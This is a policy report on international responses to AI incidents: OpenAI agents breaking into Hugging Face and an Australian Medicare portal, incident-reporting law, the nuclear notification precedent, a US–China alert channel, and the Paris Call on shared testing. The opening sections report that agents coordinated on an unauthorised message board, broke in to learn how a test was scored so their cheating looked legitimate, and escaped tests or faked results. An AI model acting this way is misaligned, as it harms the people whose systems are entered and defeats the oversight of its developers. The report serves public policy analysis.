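On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack. It showed that the company's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, and OpenAI admitted that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The same day, two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

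The outside researchers also corrected OpenAI's explanation of why its agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI (2026) had written that the agents did so to get the answers to a test. The researchers concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI might have corrected this itself eventually, but the episode is a good argument for letting outsiders see the records.

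The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. However, OpenAI limited what it asked them to examine. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. The Medicare breach happened eight days before that period began, and OpenAI's treatment of its victims came after the period ended. When the two reports appeared, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and Services Australia did not learn of it for another two weeks.

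METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder. Few were break-ins. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, although Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of none involving Australian government websites. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to the Ukrainian article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life).

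### When a company in one country harms people in another

International law dealt with cross-border harm by private companies long before AI. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The US government took up the landowners' case, and Canada agreed to arbitration. In 1941, the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible under international law even though a company ran the smelter.

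Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when it breaches its own international obligations (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). It is not normally responsible for everything a company on its territory does. If an American company's agent breaks into an Australian computer, Australia has to show that the United States failed in some duty to Australia.

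The most likely candidate is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries. The International Court of Justice explained the environmental version of this duty in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Mondaq's *ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion* summarises it as a duty of conduct, meaning that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent significant harm, including by regulating private companies, but does not have to guarantee success. A government can't decide for itself how much care is enough. Columbia Law School notes that courts judge this objectively, considering the available science, international standards and the risk of harm.

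Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends beyond the environment. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents developed on their territory and try to prevent harm to private companies and individuals abroad as well as to other states. But when governments agreed at the United Nations that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks, they called this a voluntary norm.

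Australia would have a weak case over the Medicare portal, because the harm was minor and the American government may have known nothing about the agent. The United States would also have to agree to a hearing, as Canada did over the smelter, because it no longer accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. The case would be stronger if an agent shut down a hospital network. After the disclosures of 2026, a government that hosts AI developers would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an accident.

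Even a successful claim could take too long to help. The United States and Canada first referred the smelter dispute to an international commission in 1928, 13 years before the final ruling. Victims can also sue the company directly, without their government having to prove that another state was careless. But Silja Vöneky, a German professor of international law, says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that the rules on liability for serious cross-border damage from AI are still inadequate. She says it is unclear whether the company, the state or both should pay.

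She wants governments to negotiate a treaty, and cites the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent because it lets members inspect one another's research stations without warning. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that international lawyers should respond to AI executives' warnings with urgent efforts to regulate the technology. Due diligence gives such efforts a foundation, but it would be much more useful if governments agreed on what it requires of a country with frontier developers, such as how quickly a company must warn a foreign victim.

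### How much disclosure achieved without compulsion

Defenders of self-regulation can point out that OpenAI disclosed both incidents, paused training and let outsiders read its agents' records, although no law appears to have required it to. After the attack on Hugging Face, it searched for other incidents and told more than 100 organisations worldwide what it had found. Just before the Sydney hearing, it was spending more than $500,000 a day on this search. A less honest company could have said nothing about the Medicare breach, and Australia would probably still not know about it. Reporting laws also depend on companies searching for incidents, because a company can't report what it hasn't found.

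That is strong evidence that a developer may disclose a failure voluntarily, but weaker evidence that the victim will hear in time. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within a day or so of finding the evidence, after the victim had gone public. It took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach, which nobody outside the company had noticed. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since Hugging Face had published facts that OpenAI could check and the attack on it was much more serious. But a company has less reason to hurry when nobody else knows. If the agent had found patient records or left a way back into the system, the delay could have done serious harm.

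OpenAI has since tried to disclose incidents faster. In September, it said it would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to news reports that Australian officials discussed. This is an improvement, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

### What national law could fix

A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the breach after recording it. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the agency by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, and a 48-hour deadline by 14 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

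The law would also need to specify when the reporting period starts. If it started only once a company had confirmed the facts, OpenAI's month of "validating and investigating" might not have counted towards it. Penalties also need careful design, because a company that expects to be punished for whatever it finds has a reason to stop looking. Australia expects to give some protection to companies that report on time, which should help.

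| Problem | Possible remedy | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not notice for 54 days | A duty to monitor agents during tests | The United States |
| OpenAI waited at least 29 days | A reporting deadline | Australia or the United States |
| The warning went to a public inbox and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office | A named contact and a rule on whom that contact must tell | Australia |
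| OpenAI held the evidence | A duty to preserve records and hand them over | The United States, or both under an agreement |
| A developer has no business or staff in the victim's country | Help from the developer's government | Both under an agreement |

Fixing most of what went wrong in the Medicare case therefore does not require a treaty. OpenAI has customers and staff in Australia, so Australia can penalise it for a late report. The United States could go further by requiring its AI developers to warn victims in any country, which would protect people in countries too small to influence OpenAI themselves. Sending a warning would cost a company little, though it might be embarrassing.

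National law is less useful when the developer's government does not want to help. Australia can't search a data centre in California or fine a Chinese company that has no presence in Australia. Just Security argues that governments have no diplomatic channels for responding quickly together to harm from AI, unless the harm falls into an existing category such as cybercrime. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, has a network that its members can contact at any hour for help with criminal investigations. Australia and the United States are both members, but the Australian police had not opened an investigation for which they could have asked for help.

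## Warning other countries: the 1986 nuclear convention and the US–China AI channel

Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, weeks late and through a public inbox. If governments promised to notify one another of AI incidents, a victim's country would have a second source of warnings. Notification is the smallest form of cooperation because a government only has to pass on what it knows, without changing how its companies build or test AI. Governments have had a treaty on warning one another about nuclear accidents since 1986, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

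### Chernobyl and the treaty that followed

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 km away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant, but other Swedish sites found similar readings and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. Moscow at first told Swedish diplomats it knew of no accident, then announced one that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. Other countries could have used those days to keep dairy cows indoors and warn people about fresh milk, in which radioactive iodine builds up.

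Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It took effect a month later. Negotiators could work quickly partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985.

The convention covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants, waste storage sites and similar facilities, including those run by private companies. A state must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It must therefore give a warning before it is certain of any harm abroad, but it does not have to report a leak that will clearly stay within its borders. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear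 weapons, though they may do so voluntarily.

The state must notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. It must do so "forthwith", though the convention sets no deadline in hours. The first message gives the nature, time and location of the accident. More detail must follow promptly, such as the assumed cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public. The duty covers whatever information is available, so a government can't wait until it fully understands the accident. Each state also names a contact point, which must be reachable at all hours.

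The convention sets no penalty for breaking these rules and gives the IAEA no power to inspect a site where it suspects an accident. A country can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but many states have opted out of that clause. A government that conceals an accident mainly risks its reputation.

### How the convention has worked

The IAEA runs an emergency centre that passes on warnings, and holds exercises to check that contact points answer. Japan gave the IAEA information from the first day of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. The following month, the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan said it had not broken its international obligations. Even two governments with good technical knowledge and friendly relations could disagree about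 which releases were significant enough to report.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported an accident. In 2019, Olivier Masson and colleagues used more than 1,000 air measurements to trace the release to the southern Urals in Russia. They concluded from its chemistry that it probably came from a late stage in the reprocessing of used nuclear fuel. Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses fuel in that region, but Russia denied responsibility, and nobody has publicly established what happened.

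The concentrations in Europe were too low to endanger health, so even if Mayak did cause the cloud, Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for other countries and did not have to be reported. The convention gave European governments no way to settle the matter. They knew about the release only because they could measure it themselves.

In 1987, the European Union adopted a clearer trigger for its own members: a state must notify the others when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its public from a radiological emergency. Officials know whether they have taken such measures, such as telling people to stay indoors, even if they disagree about what is significant.

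### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping first agreed to a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports, so the two sides could discuss warnings without first settling a much harder dispute.

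Each government published its own account at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American fact sheet, and the Chinese one is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
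| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel | The same |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The American account adds that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese account does not use, but the two accounts describe the channel in almost identical words. The Chinese account also says that the two countries had yet to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) calls China's one-page statement light on details, and the American one gives no more detail about how the channel would work.

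Bessent gave a fuller description in a speech on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them. They would also set up a direct channel for each country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). This is the closest thing to a public definition of the channel. It suggests that only serious incidents count and that the country whose model is involved should send the warning. But it comes from an American speech, and Shi and Liu's report of that speech for Chinese state media, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), doesn't mention the channel.

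Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

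The next day, Bessent said on television that the presidents had also agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails" without explaining them (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

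| Point | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | Both governments' written accounts, September |
| A channel for AI incidents, still to be set up | Both governments' written accounts, September |
| Prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models | Bessent's speech, 10 November |
| Greater cooperation on AI | China's written account of Shenzhen |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November |
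| Definition of an incident, deadline and contact points | Nothing public |

By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open, who would answer it or whether anyone had tested it. It is also unclear whether the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the exchange planned for November or officials still had to hold one. The channel is best regarded as a written promise to create one, with most of the details missing. The two governments would have another chance to supply them in December, when both presidents planned to attend the G20 summit in Miami.

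### Radiation and computer intrusions

| | Nuclear convention | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | Serious incidents, according to Bessent |
| Content of first warning | Nature, time and location | Not public |
| Speed | "Forthwith" | Promptly, according to Bessent |
| Who receives it | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The other government |
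| Evidence available to outsiders | Radiation measurements | Traces on the victim's own systems |
| Penalty for silence | None | None announced |

The nuclear convention works without penalties partly because a large release is hard to hide. Any country with air monitors can detect it, and a government that expects others to find out has less to gain from silence. Weather records also help to identify the source, because they show where a cloud has been and a reactor stays in one place.

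AI incidents lack most of these advantages. The victim may fail to notice an intrusion, as Australia did. Even if the victim notices, the traffic may come through rented computers in several countries, and the developer holds the rest of the evidence. An AI agent that enters a power company's network may also leave much the same traces as a military hacker, whereas nobody who detected radiation from Chernobyl would have mistaken it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that the US or Chinese government would currently know how to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction.

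An AI channel should therefore help the victim limit the damage, as a nuclear warning does, and also prevent the victim from retaliating for an attack that nobody ordered.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a precedent for this second job. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war.

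### A power company in Guangdong

Suppose an American developer tests an agent on a Sunday night. The agent escapes from the test and gets into the control network of a power company in Guangdong, China. It reads files and copies a password, but nobody loses electricity. The agent's traffic passes through rented servers in Singapore. The power company's engineers notice the intruder on Monday. The developer's monitoring raises an alert on Tuesday, and its staff confirm the cause on Friday.

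If the channel covered only incidents that caused damage, the United States would have nothing to report, even though the Chinese engineers don't know on Monday that the intruder will only read files. The nuclear convention covers releases that are likely but haven't happened, and a rule for AI could similarly cover unauthorised entry into important systems, whether or not it has caused damage.

The timing of the warning depends on when the duty to warn begins, as with a national reporting deadline. The warning can go out on Tuesday if a reasonable suspicion is enough, but on Friday at the earliest if the developer must first confirm the cause. Under the convention, countries send what they know and add to it later, which would allow a warning on Tuesday.

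The two governments also need to decide which of them is responsible for giving a warning. Bessent's description points to the United States, because the developer is American, even though the traffic came from Singapore. That rule works less well for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to break into an American hospital, the Chinese government and the model's developer might both be unaware of it. No government could report everything its country's models do, so the duty would have to be limited to what the government or its companies know or should know.

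Spying is an exception. Both governments presumably use software to spy on each other and won't report it, just as they did not accept a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons. But if they reliably reported accidents, China could take silence about the Guangdong intrusion as a sign that it was deliberate, when the developer might not have noticed it yet.

To be believable, a warning should also include something the victim can check, because a government that had ordered the attack could claim it was an accident. As an invented example, suppose Chinese officials at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect an American message calling it an accident in 90% of real accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks. That message raises their estimate that it was an accident only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. Now suppose the message also gives the agent's addresses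 and the stolen password, and says that all the agent's activity will stop at noon. An attacker would rarely give up an operation that way, so officials might expect such a message in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. Their estimate would then rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

The threshold can't be too low either. If the two governments sent each other urgent messages about every minor incident a company disclosed, officials would soon stop treating the messages as urgent.

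A usable rule might therefore require a warning within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion that an AI system has entered a power, water, hospital, financial or military network in the other country without permission. The first message would describe what the agent had reached, when, from which addresses, and whether it had stopped. In this example, China would hear by Wednesday, two days before the developer confirmed the cause but two days after Chinese engineers had noticed the intruder. Better monitoring by the developer would allow an earlier warning, but requiring it is a matter for American law. The developer would also have to tell the US government in time, and at the end of November developers still had no general federal duty to do so.

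### Reasons to doubt the channel

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks, asks whether an incident could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The two governments may have settled these details privately. If they haven't, officials could spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether the channel applies.

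The other side may also not answer a hotline call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, had complained in 2021 that earlier hotlines to China rang for hours in an empty room. Some Chinese strategists compare such lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, because they suspect that the United States wants a safe way to operate close to China's borders.

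That suspicion should be weaker for accidents that neither government wants, and China agreed to this channel in writing. The more practical remedy is to make answering routine. The IAEA tests its contact points when nothing is wrong, and two technical agencies could do the same every month. A channel that only political leaders can use is more likely to go unused when relations are bad, which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks on the dialogue. Both are also responsible for trade, and it would be risky to let a tariff dispute interrupt warnings about power stations.

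Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, has a more general doubt. In an analysis written before the September agreement, it argues that a substantial and lasting system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become more costly than cooperating. It describes four barriers:

- The United States has little reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models.
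- International institutions have little power to enforce rules.
- Companies have far more money and technical knowledge than the agencies that would supervise them.
- Governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, including what AI systems can do.

Chernobyl supports this argument. The IAEA's guidelines were available for more than a year before the explosion, but governments turned them into a treaty only after it. The September agreement also followed a summer of AI break-ins, though these were far less serious than Chernobyl.

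However, the barriers matter less for notification than for other kinds of cooperation. A government can send a warning without opening its companies' models to inspectors, giving power to an international body or agreeing with other governments on how dangerous AI will become. The third barrier still applies, since officials depend on what companies find and report, but that is mainly a problem for national law to solve.

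Notification is also compatible with the Trump administration's dislike of international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A telephone line leaves each government free to regulate its companies as it likes. This also limits its value, because a warning does not make the next accident less likely unless the government that sends it also changes its rules.

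Even if Chatham House is right about larger agreements, governments can do useful work before a crisis. The negotiators of 1986 started from existing guidelines. AI negotiators would likewise benefit from a definition of an incident, a form for the first message and a list of contacts, all already tested by officials. If governments waited, they would have to write these after an accident, while each side was still trying to find out whether it had been attacked.

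The US–China channel covers the two countries with the most frontier developers, but it leaves out most of the people their models could harm. The channel would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case. Under the nuclear convention, any country that joins is entitled to a warning if a radioactive release may affect it, even if it has no reactors. The US or China could still warn a third country voluntarily, and the Paris Call provides for early warning among a wider group that includes neither of them.

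## The Paris Call and shared testing of frontier models

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a declaration that nine governments and nine AI companies had signed by 10 November 2026. They promised to share early warnings of serious incidents and to develop common ways of testing frontier models. Shared testing is harder to arrange than sharing warnings, because governments have to agree on what to measure and get access to models that companies own.

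### The Call for Control of September 2026

The Paris Call followed an appeal backed by more governments but no companies. On 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, Finland and Norway led a group of 20 countries and the European Commission in publishing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Germany, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore were among them, but the United States and China were not. Anthony Albanese signed for Australia. The appeal appeared two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach and three days before he told the public.

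The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who had enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

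Such a threshold might be a model's ability to break into well-defended power networks without human help. If a test showed that a model could do this, the institution would call governments together to decide how to respond. The leaders did not name any thresholds, or say who would run the tests or whether governments at the meeting could order a developer to stop. Even without that power, a meeting could be useful because every government would get the same information at the same time. But governments would first need tests whose results they all accepted.

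### What the Paris signatories promised

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 participants on 9 November, many by video. Their declaration mixes firm promises with much weaker statements. The table separates the two, using the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Subject | Signatories commit or agree to | Signatories only recognise, or agree to explore |
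|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | The part that existing testing networks can play in making results comparable |
| Responsibility | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will also disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut down models they control | Governments: the need for laws that clarify liability for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers: the danger when someone removes a model's safeguards |
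| Information | Share information and support reporting and early warning. Governments will also offer whistleblowers confidential channels | The value of classifying incidents alike and sharing timely information on serious ones; whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |

Policymakers only recognised the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm abroad. This gives a foreign victim nothing to rely on in court. Some news reports, including ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), described it as a commitment to clarify responsibility.

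Several of the firm promises are also weaker than they look. "Strict compliance" with national safety standards adds little in a country that has none. Developers will support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise by doing what it already does. This promise is much weaker than the mandatory testing in the Call for Control. It also commits Anthropic and OpenAI to less than their chief executives offered in September, when both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

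The shutdown promise is more useful because it covers training and internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face during internal tests. However, the promise applies only to models the developer controls, which excludes stolen copies and open-weight models that others have downloaded.

The promise of early warning has no deadline, no list of contacts and no definition of a serious incident. OpenAI could have signed it in June, waited 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and still argued that it had kept the promise.

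### Who signed

The first lists of signatories, including the one in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), differed from the list that the Dutch government published a day later.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
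| Companies | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Cohere, Mistral AI, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same, without Sakana AI |

Neither government explained why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, was missing from the second list. The Canadian list also includes four civil-society groups, such as LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The European Union, whose law already places binding duties on developers, had no official representative there, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The declaration remains open to new signatories, but no government or company appears to have announced joining since 10 November.

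Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control are on the Dutch list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. About 60 countries, including China, signed an earlier and more general text, the closing statement of a Paris summit in February 2025, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). Britain refused to sign that statement, partly because it thought the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance (RUSI, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*). Britain did sign the Call for Control in November 2026, but China did not. The United States signed neither text.

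### Why governments would test together

One capable government could test a frontier model and publish the results for everyone's benefit, which makes a good test what Barrett calls a "single best effort". But the government needs access to the model, and a developer can refuse to show an unreleased model to a foreign institute or offer only the version that customers will use. With only that version, testers would struggle to find out what the model could do if a thief removed its safeguards.

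The United States could require its developers to give testers access, but Britain and Kenya have to ask unless they make testing a condition of sale. According to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*, companies argue that opening their models too far would expose vulnerabilities and sensitive data, while researchers argue that rigorous audits require deep access. Governments that accept one another's tests can make developers a better offer, because one thorough evaluation by people the company has vetted could replace ten separate ones.

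Institutes also need comparable methods. Suppose two institutes give a model the same set of hacking tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt. The first institute allows one attempt per task and finds a success rate of about 20%. The second allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it will find a success rate of about 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If governments had agreed to meet when a model solved half the tasks, only the second institute's result would trigger a meeting.

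A common method would also let institutes combine their results. An institute that finds a 20% success rate on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If four institutes each ran 50 different tasks in the same way and got the same overall rate, the margin would fall to about 5.5 points.

Most countries have no institute that could run such tests. The public repository would help them, but it would contain only "non-sensitive" findings, a term the declaration does not define. If testers discovered how to make a model attack a power grid, they would be right not to publish the method. But a country whose power companies use the model would badly need the warning, and would have to get it confidentially from a government that trusted that country with the details.

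On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain was opening up the expertise of its AI Security Institute to other governments. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

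### What the testing network has done

Government institutes already test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is a forum for technical cooperation and cannot require developers to submit models for testing.

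Its first three joint exercises were mainly attempts to find out how to test well.

| Exercise | What members tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, using Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 | Small differences in method can change the results |
| 2025, languages | The safeguards of two open-weight models, using more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages | Safeguards varied between languages, and automated graders were not always as reliable as people |
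| 2025, agents | Whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyber tasks | How to run and compare such tests, more than how the models ranked |

The language exercise gives the clearest reason to cooperate. It included Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. An institute that tested only in English could have declared a model's safeguards sound without noticing that they were weaker in other languages. Kenya's participation therefore helped countries with much larger budgets as well as its own people.

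These exercises do not show that the network could judge whether a new frontier model is safe to release. The first two used models that anyone could download, so members did not have to negotiate access. The third included some closed models, but its purpose was to improve testing methods. Testing a secret model in the few weeks before its launch, and then agreeing on what the results mean, would be much harder.

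Even with an agreed result, a shared test can't prove that a model that passes is safe, though it can show that one model is more dangerous than another or that a safeguard has failed. Britain's institute told Burnham in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

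### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise what researchers know about AI's risks and benefits. They do not test models or make rules. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings.

The panel could help with one barrier that Chatham House identified, governments' growing disagreement about basic facts. A country with no testing institute may be more willing to accept a summary by scientists from many countries than one by an American company or a British agency. On 21 September, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Aguirre's (2026) *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute. But the panel depends on evidence that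 others collect, so it can't tell governments much about a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

### One institution or many

The Call for Control raised the possibility of a single institution with several jobs. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) make a related case for a system centred on the United Nations in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. They worry that governance is fragmenting while countries differ widely in their ability to manage AI. A central system could give countries without AI developers a say in the rules. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

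Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, consider centralisation premature. They prefer many overlapping groups, because some can succeed while others fail, and each can change as the technology does. Governments that already trust one another can also cooperate more deeply than they could in a body that includes everyone, which has to work within "narrower common ground". They compare this arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body, but acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy to it later.

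This argument predates the break-ins of 2026, but it still applies well to testing. Ten institutes can try different methods and copy the best one without needing approval from a UN assembly. The argument is less persuasive for verification. If governments ever agree to limits that each would gain by secretly breaking, overlapping groups of friendly countries won't be enough, because the countries that most need to check one another will be in different groups.

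### Limits, enforcement and the American objection

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Paris Call is too weak, Stanciuc reports. The signatories did not agree on shared limits to the risks that developers may take. Tests under a common framework could therefore measure a model's dangers very well without any agreement on which results are unacceptable. Diario Huarpe adds that the declaration has no sanctions or binding deadlines, and gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown.

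Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's content, but argued that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". He thinks such statements at least signal a government's approach, but cannot replace serious regulation.

Defenders can reply that voluntary texts often come before law, as the guidelines behind the nuclear convention did. A government that has used a common incident form for a year will find it easier to require it by law. Countries can also share tests while keeping different laws. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but said countries could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

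But the nuclear guidelines became a treaty only after the Chernobyl accident, and a voluntary programme can also reduce pressure for stronger rules, as Responsible Care may have done. The Paris Call would be more likely to lead to law if its signatories set deadlines for the common framework and the repository, so that outsiders could see whether they met them.

The US government objects to international regulation itself. Aguirre reports that on 22 September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, raised the same worry about the dialogue with China. There is a reasonable case for this position. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, so it would bear much of the burden of common rules that other countries helped to write, and some of those countries would benefit if American companies slowed down. The rules might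 also bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, because outsiders would find it harder to check compliance in a closed political system.

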